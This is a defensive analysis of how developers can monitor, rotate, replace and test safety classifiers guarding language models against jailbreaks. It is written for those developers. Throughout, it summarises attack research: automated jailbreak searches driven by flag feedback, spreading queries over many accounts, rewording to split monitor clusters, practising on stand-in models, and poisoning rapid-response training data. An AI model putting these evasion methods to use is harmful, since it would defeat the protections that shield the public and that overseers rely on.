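In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had defeated two deployed classifier systems using only feedback on whether each query was flagged. The search used 660,000 to 800,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately does not take earlier attempts into account. The paper recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts, and gives bans for repeated flags as an example.

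If the developer closed each account after 500 messages, a search of that size would need between 1,320 and 1,600 accounts. Getting that many would be a serious obstacle for most people, but the copying campaign used 24,000. Against a large group, the developer would also have to compare messages across accounts.

Researchers have tried similar monitoring on other classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed monitoring each account's sequence of queries, because searches for adversarial images usually send many near-copies of one picture. *Blacklight* (2020) found that this detector caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against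 Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), but later attacks evaded it. For malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) limited the evasion rate to about 18% at most, compared with 60% or more in most cases for earlier monitors. None of these monitors can detect an attack that someone prepares entirely offline, and similar monitoring can't detect a jailbreak that an attacker develops on a stand-in model.

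Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for language models. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, they built a monitor for cyberattacks spread over many accounts. It scores each request separately, then groups it with earlier requests of similar meaning from other users. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the newest one. About 99% of traffic skips this last step and has almost no delay.

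Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false positive rate. Both catch rates are based on a lenient measure, which counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests.

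The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Six testers who had full knowledge of it spent two months sending more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs. They tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak after switching IDs, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Adding more text within a long conversation did not have the same effect. This supports UK AISI's advice fairly directly, although the testers could still delay detection by changing their vocabulary, which split related requests into separate groups.

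A monitor can also use evidence that attackers cannot probe. Sethi and colleagues suggested leaving some informative features out of the deployed classifier and using them only to recognise attacks afterwards. A developer could similarly run a second classifier that blocks nothing and only adds to an account's record, which would give attackers no response to learn from. The developer would lose the chance to block those requests immediately, so this suits a classifier with too many false positives to block requests by itself.

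### False alarms and privacy

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse 14,700 of every million honest conversations. Anthropic's final classifier system flagged 500 requests per million, which would affect at most 5,000 conversations per million even if each contained ten requests. If 100 conversations in a million came from attackers and the monitor caught all of them, more than 99% of its refusals would still affect honest users. A refusal is therefore far too little evidence for a ban, though it can justify a closer check.

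Honest people also behave in coordinated ways. Khilar tested monitors for model copying on real chat logs. Monitors that watched single accounts caught almost nothing, while one that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But that monitor also raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when harmless users ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts. Students with the same homework, or a company testing its own product, could look much the same.

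In Khilar's successful tests, the attackers held between 14% and 50% of the monitored accounts. No detector was both sensitive and reliable when that share was 2.5% or below, and even a thousand accounts would be a much smaller share of a large service. Cross-account comparison worked better for extending an investigation. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts and the campaign's size, it identified 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. A jailbreak search may also be easier to spot than copying, because so many of its messages are flagged.

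In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved a stricter limit for harmful tasks that attackers split into harmless-looking requests. If attackers can retry and use accounts that the service can't link, no monitor that examines only the requests can provide strong protection with few false blocks. Their suggested remedies include reliable ways to link identities and a cost for opening new accounts, though stronger identity checks reduce privacy and exclude some people.

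Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. The developer has to keep past requests, and a monitor like Brown and colleagues' shows a language model conversations from several users at once, and most of those users may be honest. Storing numerical fingerprints instead of text gives only limited protection, because a fingerprint must preserve much of a request's meaning to match reworded versions of it. Some customers' agreements forbid the developer to retain their data at all.

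Keeping only flagged requests, and only for a few weeks, would reduce the problem. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the developer would store 500 requests per million and still have every failed attempt in a jailbreak search. The successful attempts would be missing, so investigators might learn that someone had searched for a jailbreak but not which one they had found.

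## Rotating and replacing classifiers

A developer who notices someone searching for a jailbreak can close the accounts involved, but the weakness remains until the classifier changes. According to Cho and colleagues, the network security method of moving target defence assumes that nobody can make a system perfectly secure, so the defender should aim to waste the attacker's time and effort. The idea has roots in 1970s research on fault tolerance, in which engineers wrote several versions of the same program so that a mistake in one would not bring down the whole system. A US government research programme drew attention to it as a security method in 2009, and the field then grew quickly.

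The most familiar example is memory-address randomization. Some attacks make a program jump to code at a particular memory address. Operating systems therefore load programs at random addresses, and an attacker who guesses wrong usually crashes the program. Cho and colleagues describe a survey in which 120 security experts assessed 39 moving-target techniques. Memory-address randomization and a related method ranked highest for effectiveness relative to cost, and randomizing the network ranked lowest. The survey measured effectiveness only by how much work a technique creates for the attacker, which is easy to calculate for memory addresses.

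### Guessing a moving address

Suppose an attacker has to guess 16 bits of an address, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities. If the program restarts at the same address after each crash, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess. Every possibility is equally likely to be the right one, so finding it takes about 32,768 guesses on average.

If the system picks a new random address after every failed guess, the attacker can no longer rule out addresses, because the program may move to one already tried. Each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, so the attacker needs 65,536 guesses on average. This is only twice as many as a fixed address requires, and adding one random bit to the fixed address would have the same effect. At ten guesses a second, the average attack takes 55 minutes against the fixed address and 1 hour 49 minutes against the moving one. Against a fixed address with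 40 unknown bits, it would take about 1,700 years on average.

Repeatedly moving a program's code helps much more against an attacker who has learned its address than against one who is guessing. If another flaw in the program reveals the address, a fixed location gives no further protection, but if the code keeps moving, the attacker has to use the information before the next move.

The same is true of classifiers. Suppose a developer has four classifiers, and an attacker has four jailbreaks, each of which passes a different one. If the system keeps using one classifier, the attacker tries the jailbreaks in turn and needs 2.5 attempts on average. If the system picks a classifier at random for every attempt, the average rises to four. The extra 1.5 attempts barely slow an attacker who already has all four jailbreaks. An attacker who is still studying one classifier loses more when the developer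 removes it, but how much more depends on whether the developer later brings it back.

### Attackers who adapt to the schedule

*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) simulated attackers who could learn a defender's schedule. The defender switched a computer to a different operating system each round. The attackers needed about 25 rounds to build each exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and they scored only after controlling the computer for three rounds in a row.

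An exploit always worked on the system it targeted, and it worked on another system with a probability equal to the similarity of the two systems' code. Four of the five systems were versions of Linux, whose code was between 59% and 87% similar. The fifth, FreeBSD, was less than 4% similar to any of them.

Winterrose and colleagues compared two schedules. One picked at random among all five systems but never used the same one twice in a row. The other cycled through two versions of Linux and FreeBSD in a fixed order, so that each system differed as much as possible from the one before. The simulation began with 30 random attack strategies and let the most successful ones survive and recombine for 100 generations.

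In the fixed cycle, every stretch of three rounds included FreeBSD, and an attacker with exploits for both Linux systems had only about a 7% chance of getting past it, so the successful attackers learned to invest heavily in a FreeBSD exploit. Under the random schedule, 45% of three-round stretches (4/5 × 3/4 × 3/4) contained no FreeBSD, so attackers mostly ignored it and relied on Linux exploits that worked on several systems.

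The fixed cycle was the better defence in games of 75 rounds, and the random schedule was better in games of 125. Attackers began to score against the random schedule around round 40, when an efficient attacker might have two exploits. They began to score against the fixed cycle just before round 60, but their scores rose sharply after round 75, when they could have exploits for all three systems.

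For a developer with several classifiers, this suggests that differences between the classifiers delay attackers, and that unpredictability matters more once attackers have had time to work on all of them. The simulation also suggests that attackers will concentrate on the most unusual classifier if they know they have to pass it, so the developer should test that one especially hard.

However, requiring the attacker to succeed three times in a row favours the defender. A jailbreak has to pass only once to get an answer, so an attacker could immediately start using the first one that works. An earlier study of spam filters, which Winterrose and colleagues cite, is closer to this case. It found that choosing the active filter uniformly at random worked best against an adaptive adversary, although the attackers in that study could only work on the filters they had been shown.

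### Why a fixed pool stops helping

Suppose a developer rotates daily among classifiers A, B and C, and an attacker needs three days of access to a classifier to find a jailbreak for it. The attacker finishes with A on day 7, B on day 8 and C on day 9. When A returns on day 10, the attacker has a working jailbreak, and will have one every day from then on. If the developer had used only A, the attacker would have been ready on day 4, so rotation provides a one-time delay of six days. Rotating among eight classifiers would increase the delay to 21 days, but the developer would have to train and maintain all eight.

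These figures assume that each jailbreak passes only one classifier and that the attacker can't practise on a stand-in. If the classifiers share weaknesses, the delay is shorter. Once an attacker can pass every classifier in the pool, no schedule will keep them out for long, including one that varies the order or draws a classifier for each request, as discussed earlier.

Only replacement removes a weakness permanently, but a developer can still benefit from a pool of classifiers by keeping some in reserve. Once trained and tested, a reserve classifier can be deployed as soon as someone breaks the current one. Attackers have never studied it, so it works like a replacement prepared in advance. The developer can use each reserve this way only once, and then has to train another.

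### A model of regular replacement

A simple model shows how often a developer would have to replace a classifier for this to make much difference. Let T be the number of days between replacements, and let D be the number of days an attacker needs to find a jailbreak for a new classifier, with D less than T. Let t be the chance that the attacker's old jailbreak still works after a replacement.

If the old jailbreak still works, the attacker can use it for the whole period. Otherwise, the attacker spends D days finding a new one and can use that for the remaining T − D days. The average share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is therefore

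t + (1 − t)(T − D)/T.

Suppose D is 3 days and t is 0.3. These numbers are invented, since no developer has published real ones. Replacing the classifier every 14 days leaves the attacker with a working jailbreak 85% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 11/14). Replacing it every 4 days lowers that to 47.5% (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/4).

Equivalently, the attacker is locked out for a share (1 − t) × D/T of the time. As long as D stays below T, halving the time between replacements doubles this share, and so does doubling the time it takes to break each classifier. The table shows the share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak when D is 3 days.

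| Time between replacements | Replacements per year | t = 0 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| 14 days | 26 | 79% | 85% | 94% |
| 7 days | 52 | 57% | 70% | 87% |
| 4 days | 91 | 25% | 47.5% | 77.5% |

Replacing the classifier weekly with a fairly different one (t = 0.3) works better than replacing it every four days with a similar one (t = 0.7). Retraining on nearly the same data from a different random starting point is quick but probably leaves t high. A developer can measure t for a particular collection of jailbreaks by running the collection against the new classifier before release.

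The model assumes that the attacker starts work as soon as the classifier changes and takes equally long each time. Real attackers may take a while to notice the change, which would increase the lockout, but they also get faster with practice. The model also assumes that every new classifier is as strong as the last. If a developer lowers standards to keep to a four-day schedule, D will fall and cancel some of the benefit.

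Replacing classifiers frequently is worth the trouble only if each one is hard to break. If an attacker has an automated tool that finds a new jailbreak in ten minutes, replacing the classifier every four days locks them out for less than 0.2% of the time.

The share of time that a jailbreak works is also a poor measure of the risk from someone who needs it only briefly. Even in the best case in the table, the attacker has a working jailbreak for one day in four, which is enough time to ask ten questions about a chemical weapon. Replacing classifiers is more useful against continuing misuse, such as a criminal service that needs answers every day, or against people who copy an old jailbreak from a website and can't make their own.

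### Moving-target proposals for AI models

Some proposed moving-target defences for image classifiers draw on a pool of different networks. According to the related-work section of a later paper on language models, MTDeep (2019) uses networks with different structures, and Morphence (2021) uses a pool that includes adversarially trained networks. As with the randomized ensembles discussed earlier, a difference in structure alone is weak evidence that networks are vulnerable to different attacks.

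In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) varied which language model supplies the answer. Their system draws on the outputs of several chatbots and filters out unsafe or unhelpful answers. In tests with existing adversarial queries, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.5% to 0% and the refusal rate from 50% to 0%. The filter may account for much of the improvement, because it would remove harmful answers even if the system always used the same chatbots. The tests also don't show how the system would do against an attack designed to get past both the selection and the filter.

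*FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) varies a language model's settings without changing the model itself. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the settings control how likely it is to choose less probable words. FlexLLM tests many combinations of settings in advance on harmful prompts, then picks one at random for each answer, with odds that depend on the test results. It also varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. An application developer can do this without access to the model's parameters.

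Tests of FlexLLM used four jailbreak methods on five fairly small models. On Dolphin, a model without the usual safety restrictions, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 33% with no defence to 15% with FlexLLM. It fell from 9% to 3% on Vicuna and from 3% to 1% on Llama 2. No attack succeeded on the other two models, even without a defence. The paper's headline result is a fall from 74% to 0%, but the 74% seems to be the success rate of one attack against a rival defence that made it work better. With no defence, that attack succeeded 10% of the time.

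A separate test in the same paper suggests that varying the settings contributed very little. When Chen and colleagues picked a setting at random for each answer, without favouring the safer ones, attacks on Dolphin succeeded 49% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for one fixed setting. On Vicuna, the random version did slightly worse, at 13% compared with 11.5%. FlexLLM's improvement therefore probably came from finding safer settings and better system prompts. To find out whether random choice adds anything, a tester would have to compare FlexLLM with its safest combination, used every time.

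Chen and colleagues tested what they called an adaptive attack, in which the attacker tells the model to avoid phrases such as "I'm sorry" that FlexLLM uses to recognise refusals. Two attack methods failed every time on Llama 2, but they had also failed every time on that model with no defence, so the test couldn't have shown whether FlexLLM helped. An attacker could also resend each message to get a new combination of settings every time, with the advantages Lucas and colleagues described.

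### Learning from observed attacks

Replacing classifiers on a schedule is meant to give attackers a new obstacle each time. Developers can make replacement more effective by training the new classifier on attacks that got past the old one, which lowers the chance that an old jailbreak still works. The new classifier may also catch related jailbreaks, so that the next one takes longer to find.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues studied how well this works when the developer has seen only a few examples of an attack. The developer generates many similar jailbreaks from those examples and trains the classifier on them. In their benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of attacks, including kinds that were not in the training data, and modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. They found that generating the extra examples was important for recognising new attacks.

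Suppose a developer replaces the classifier only after an attack, and takes W days to detect the attack and deploy an update. The attacker has a working jailbreak for W days, then goes without one for (1 − t) × D days on average. The attacker therefore has a working jailbreak for W/(W + (1 − t)D) of the time. With W = 2, D = 3 and t = 0.3, that is 2/4.1, or 49%, about the same as if the developer replaced the classifier every four days, but the developer does this work only while someone is attacking.

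The result improves if the update teaches the classifier something about the attack. If t falls to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the share falls to 41%. If the next jailbreak also takes six days to find instead of three, the share falls to 26%. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate that a good update is worth more than a new classifier with different weaknesses, because it can increase the attacker's work for every later jailbreak.

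Two experiments give some idea of how much classifiers learn. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with a toll-road company that wanted to protect a customer service chatbot, and built a small classifier that updates itself when it receives unfamiliar text. In their first test, Llama Guard, a much larger classifier, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they disguised the requests with three published jailbreak methods.

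Yang and colleagues tested their own classifier on ten published attack methods. For each method, they updated the classifier with one example at a time and measured how many of 50 other examples it caught after each update. It reached its best result after a median of two updates, though one method took 38. Each update took less than a second. These results are encouraging for a developer who has already identified an attack, but none of the attacks changed in response to the updates.

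Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real contest in *DARWIN*. They paired a classifier with an automated attacker that kept adding new methods, and repeatedly trained the classifier on the attacks it faced. Attacks from families kept out of the training succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the classifier and 26% of the time against the last one. When the attacker in training had a fixed set of methods, the rate fell only to 49%. The classifier therefore seems to have learned something general from the variety of attacks.

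However, the attacker also improved. A later version succeeded 84% of the time against an early version of the classifier, and unseen attacks still beat the final classifier about one time in four. Before any of this training, the automated attacker got past the model the new classifier was based on for 99.7% of requests, after fewer than three queries on average. In that test, the attacker only had to avoid being flagged, which is much easier than getting a useful answer through a full safeguard stack. Still, the result suggests that D can be minutes for a weak classifier, though it is probably far longer for a strong system such as Anthropic's.

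### Noticing that an attack has succeeded

A developer can't respond to a jailbreak that nobody has noticed. A classifier produces no error message when it lets a harmful request through, and periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out. With D = 3 and t = 0.05, if detection took two weeks, the attacker would have a working jailbreak 83% of the time, even if the developer could train and release an update instantly.

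Leong tested an alarm that compares a classifier's most recent 100 scores with a stored sample of normal ones. When the incoming messages changed abruptly, the alarm responded after about 40 messages on average. But the new messages in these tests were mostly harmful, while a real jailbreak might appear in one message in a million. A successful jailbreak also gets a harmless-looking score, so it would hardly affect the average score. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common until Leong adjusted the alarm to that traffic. This method could detect a large change in how people use a service, but a developer would need other ways to find individual jailbreaks, such as comparing activity across accounts or paying outsiders to report them.

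AdaptiveGuard checks each message separately for unfamiliarity. It recognised about 95% of the jailbreaks in the test, but it also flagged roughly 33 of 954 plainly worded requests, or 3.5%. If it flagged harmless requests at that rate on a real service, and one message in 10,000 were a jailbreak, it would flag about 350 harmless messages for every jailbreak. A classifier that learned to block every flagged message would soon become useless. Yang and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by updating the classifier only on messages they knew to be jailbreaks. A real developer would have to check the flagged messages first, which takes time.

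Checking also matters because attackers can write some of the messages the classifier learns from. *Rapid Poison* reports that attackers can slip corrupted examples into a rapid-response system's training data and make the updated classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. A developer should therefore not let live traffic change a classifier without review. The paper also reports that Anthropic uses rapid response in the safeguards for its more capable models.

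### Forgetting, overblocking and retesting

Training a classifier on new attacks can make it forget old ones, so that old jailbreaks work again, much as they do under rotation. Qi and colleagues ran earlier versions of their attacker against later versions of the classifier, and the later classifiers still resisted them. They started each round of training from the previous classifier and mixed in ordinary requests, which may have helped.

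The evidence from AdaptiveGuard is weaker. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained a single classifier on all ten jailbreak methods in turn, and it caught 100% of the test examples. But they tested each method just after the classifier had learned it and didn't report retesting the first method after the tenth, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier still caught earlier methods. They also found that updating only a small part of the classifier preserved its performance on ordinary requests better than updating all of it. On a combined measure of catching harmful requests and avoiding false alarms, the classifier scored 85% after the smaller updates and 80% after the full ones.

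Updates can also produce false positives, because a classifier may learn to recognise the disguise instead of the harmful request inside it. For example, if all the encoded text in its training data comes from jailbreaks, it may start blocking programmers who use encoded text for ordinary reasons. AdaptiveGuard's tests would not have revealed this problem, since their harmless requests were all in plain language.

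Qi and colleagues varied the harmless examples in a classifier's training data to measure how this affected its blocking of harmless requests. When the data included harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones, the classifier allowed 98.8% of a set of everyday questions and 80% of a harder set, in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. These figures fell to 81.5% and 59% without the disguised harmless examples, and to 58.2% and 25% with no harmless examples at all. A developer who trains an update only on captured jailbreaks could therefore stop the attack but also block a large share of harmless requests. Even the best version blocked one in five of the harder harmless requests, which would be far too many for a hospital or a security company.

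Replacing a classifier can disrupt customers even when the overall false positive rate stays the same. Suppose an application sends the same request every day, and each new classifier has an independent 0.1% chance of flagging it. If the classifier is replaced every 14 days, the chance that the application breaks within a year is about 2.6%. If it is replaced every four days, the chance is 8.7%. Across thousands of applications, customers who had changed nothing would regularly see failures.

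The developer has to test every replacement against old and new jailbreaks and for false positives, and human testing is expensive. Repeating the 1,700 hours of testing on Anthropic's final system within four days would take about 53 people working eight hours a day. A developer that replaces classifiers on a regular schedule can test the next one while the current one is in use. After an attack, the jailbreak keeps working while the developer tests a replacement, so a reserve classifier that has already passed its tests is most valuable then.

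A developer without a reserve could first deploy a narrow filter for the particular jailbreak. A narrow filter is quicker to test because it affects few requests, though an attacker can probably get around it with small changes. It would give the developer some time to train a classifier that recognises the whole family of attacks. If account records show that the filter stops most of the misuse, the developer can spend longer testing the new classifier. If the attacker quickly finds a variation, deploying the classifier becomes more urgent, and a temporary rise in false positives may be less harmful than a delay.

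## Testing the tactics and stating what they add

A developer can't work out from published results how much secrecy, randomization or rotation will add to its safeguards, because that depends on how far its classifiers share weaknesses and on who attacks them, so it has to measure the effect itself. The order of the tests matters, because a result from testers who know little about the safeguards is hard to interpret without one from testers who know everything about them.

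### Give the testers the full design

The developer should first tell the testers which classifiers exist, how often the system picks each one, when it rotates them and what it hides from the public. Otherwise the developer may mistake the testers' ignorance for strength in the classifiers. The prompt-injection defence MELON, for example, did much better against attackers who didn't know its design.

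The testers should then build attacks for this particular system, since a collection of published jailbreaks is useful only as a first check.

### Test each classifier alone

Next, the developer switches off the random choice and lets the testers attack one classifier at a time, with any other randomness fixed. Lucas and colleagues recommend fixed versions because they are simpler to evaluate. If the same message always gets the same response, a tester can see whether a change in wording helped the attack.

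This step catches a weak classifier that an average would hide. Suppose a system picks among four classifiers with equal probability. Three of them stop every attempt and the fourth lets through 20%. In a test of the whole system, attackers succeed 5% of the time, which might look acceptable, but removing the fourth classifier would bring that rate to zero. If the developer rotates the four daily instead, the average is still 5%, but on every fourth day attackers succeed 20% of the time.

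Averages over different kinds of request can mislead in the same way. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The defending model does a job such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets, and the attacking model controls part of the text the defender reads. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.9% of its battles and GPT-5.4 lost 9.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a scenario where the defender had to protect an earlier user's password, Opus lost 9 battles out of 15 and GPT-5.4 lost one.

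Jain and colleagues repeated that scenario with 60 battles per model. Opus lost 30, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3. The average loss rate is about 22%, less than half of Opus's 50%. In another scenario, with forged review scores, Gemini lost 26 of 60 and Opus lost none. A developer therefore needs separate results for each classifier on each kind of request.

The testers should also replay every successful attack against the other classifiers. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times against each of three models. The attacks worked again on the original target in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. However, attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed on Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A tester who replayed only the Gemini attacks against GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the two models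 shared few weaknesses. Since replays against the original target failed about a third of the time, a single failed replay doesn't prove that a developer has fixed a weakness.

Even if attacks rarely transfer between classifiers in either direction, one wording might still beat them all, as Dbouk and Shanbhag found with image classifiers. Testers have to look for such a wording directly.

### Test the deployed mixture with retries

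The developer now turns the random choice or rotation back on and lets the testers retry with the same rate limits and error messages as ordinary customers. This keeps the developer from mistaking the success rate on a first attempt for the level of protection.

Jain and colleagues gave their attackers up to 15 rounds. The attackers remembered earlier attempts and responses, while the defender started afresh each time. In the first round, attackers won none of their battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of those against Gemini. By the fifteenth, their success rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Their conference abstract gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds, with the same 0% to 1% at the start.

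| Rounds allowed | Battles won by the attacker, all three defenders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

The success rate was still rising when the battles ended, so 11.4% is not an upper limit. Learning from earlier attempts mattered more than the number of attempts. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none. The benchmark covers prompt injection and leaks of private data, and its defenders had no separate classifiers, so these rates don't predict how well a safeguard stack would perform. They still suggest that testers who only resend messages will miss much of what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

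Several details of the test can change the result:

- **Conversations.** When the defender remembered earlier rounds, the success rate of the same attacker fell from 57% to 31%. Real attackers can open a new conversation whenever they like, so testers should too.
- **Attackers.** Opus won 16.8% of its battles as an attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. Using all three attacking models uncovered about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though it took three times as many battles. Models may also refuse to attempt some attacks, so a developer needs human testers as well.
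- **Scoring.** In a scenario about confidential vendor assessments, the main scoring rule found no successful attacks in 45 battles. A broader rule, which searched the whole output for forbidden text, found 24. Some of those only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so a tester has to read the outputs before trusting either number.

Account bans complicate this step, because a banned tester stops producing results. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest letting testers continue after a ban and adding the time a real attacker would have lost. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a search triggers 12 bans and each new account takes two days, the developer adds 24 days to the search time.

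### Withhold information again

To measure what secrecy adds, the developer needs new testers, since the first group can't forget what they know. The developer randomly gives comparable teams either the full design or only public information, and gives all teams equal budgets. Without this comparison, the developer might credit secrecy with a delay that comes from the classifiers.

Here are invented results for a system that guards one dangerous subject. The last column is the time a typical team needed to get all the required answers.

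| Arrangement | What the testers know | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier every time | Full design | 20 |
| Random draw | Full design | 25 |
| Random draw | Public information only | 40 |
| All classifiers on every request | Full design | 70 |

The random draw adds 5 days and secrecy adds another 15. Running all the classifiers adds 50 days without any secrecy, so this developer should consider paying for the extra computing before relying on either tactic. A 5-day difference could also come from one team being more skilled than another, and the developer would need many teams to rule that out.

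If money allows, the developer can test the effect of withholding one detail at a time. If hiding the reason for a block doesn't measurably delay attackers, for example, the developer can show users the reason without weakening security.

### Repeat after each replacement

Results for a retired classifier don't carry over to its successor. The developer should recheck the false positive rate, rerun the old jailbreaks to catch weaknesses that have returned, and let testers search for new ones.

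A developer who replaces classifiers every few days can't repeat the whole procedure each time. The developer could instead run a short test on each replacement and a full one every few months, and base public claims on whichever result is worse. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case also keeps testers working after release, giving them months to search for jailbreaks and a budget to buy ones that other people have found.

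### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts on a system that picks among four classifiers with equal chance, and every attempt fails. If each attempt has probability p of getting through, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer has a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives this bound quickly.

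The 1% bound applies to the mixture of four classifiers. Each classifier screened only about 75 of the attempts, so its own bound is about 3/75, or 4%. The mixture's bound implies the same figure, because one classifier could let through 4% and the average would still be 1% if the other three let through nothing.

To get a bound of 1% for every classifier, the testers would need 300 attempts on each, or 1,200 in total. A rarely used classifier is even harder to assess through the mixture. A classifier that the system picked 5% of the time would judge about 15 of the 300 attempts, and its bound would be about 18%. Testing each classifier alone avoids this, because the developer decides how many attempts each one receives.

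All these bounds assume that attempts are drawn independently at random from a fixed population, and that future attackers will draw from the same population. But adaptive testers base each attempt on the ones before it, and 300 messages may be 60 variations on each of five ideas. If the variations on an idea all succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made five attempts, and the upper bound is 45%.

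The chance of success also changes as the tester learns. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers who couldn't see their earlier attempts lost all 36 battles, which gives an upper limit of 9.6% on their success rate. The same models won 36% of the time when they could see their earlier attempts, so the limit applies only to attackers who don't learn.

Failed attacks, however many, don't show that a system can resist methods the testers never tried. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak next month may succeed almost every time against the same system. A developer should therefore report the testers' methods, skill and time spent, as well as the number of attempts.

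Counting teams instead of messages also helps. If 20 teams work separately for 100 hours each and all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed in 100 hours is about 14%. This is less impressive than 1%, but it measures something closer to what a real attacker does.

### Stating the benefit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for building the part that concerns misuse:

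1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence on the whole system or on its parts, with help from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

Secrecy belongs in the first step, because it is an assumption that the attacker does not know which layer blocked a request. Once the developer writes that assumption down, a reviewer can ask what happens if it is false. Rotation and replacement belong in the second step, among the measures that maintain the other safeguards.

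Clymer and colleagues show how to turn test results into an estimate of risk. They consider a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Testers produce a curve relating the time they spend evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests they get answered. The developer adds this time to the time the attempt would take with an unprotected model, then estimates how many people would persist that long.

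Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests adds E(r) days, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success.

To apply the invented results above, suppose the project takes 20 days with an unprotected model, and that out of 100 people who start, 50 would persist for 20 days, 16 for 45 days and 10 for 60 days. With the random draw and no secrecy, the project takes 20 + 25 = 45 days, so 16 people persist to the end. With secrecy it takes 20 + 40 = 60 days, so 10 do. Secrecy therefore reduces the number who persist to the end by 6 out of 100 while the secret holds.

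A claim of this kind needs four parts:

- **The added time or cost, and for whom.** "Hiding the layer adds 15 working days for a novice" is a claim that someone can test. "Hiding the layer improves security" is not.
- **An expiry date.** If a secret has a 5% chance of leaking each month, the chance that it leaks within a year is 46%. The claim should lapse after a few months, or sooner if the developer changes the safeguards, unless new tests support it.
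- **A leak scenario.** In the example, a leak raises the number of people who persist from 10 to 16. The developer should say whether the risk would still be acceptable and, if not, what it would do and how quickly.
- **A sign of failure that the developer monitors.** The developer should choose the sign and the level that triggers a response before release, when there is less temptation to explain away bad news.

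For the leak scenario, a developer could adapt a simulation by Clymer and colleagues in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes a deployment's safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to turn answers into harm. A developer who can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The simulation could instead start from a leaked design, which would usually do less damage than a working universal jailbreak. The method doesn't suit harms that take only a few days or a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave those cases unresolved. They call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so a developer should try several values for each one.

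Moderation flags are one possible sign of failure. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of a long round of testing, universal attacks on the company's full system took sophisticated techniques and raised many flags during development. A cluster of flags from related accounts may therefore mean that someone is searching for such an attack. A quiet period is weaker evidence that nobody is, since an attacker who practises on a stand-in model raises few flags. The black-market price of a jailbreak is another possible sign. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Buying them removes them from sale, and the lower price shows that the safeguards have become cheaper to beat.

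### Whether secrecy deserves any credit

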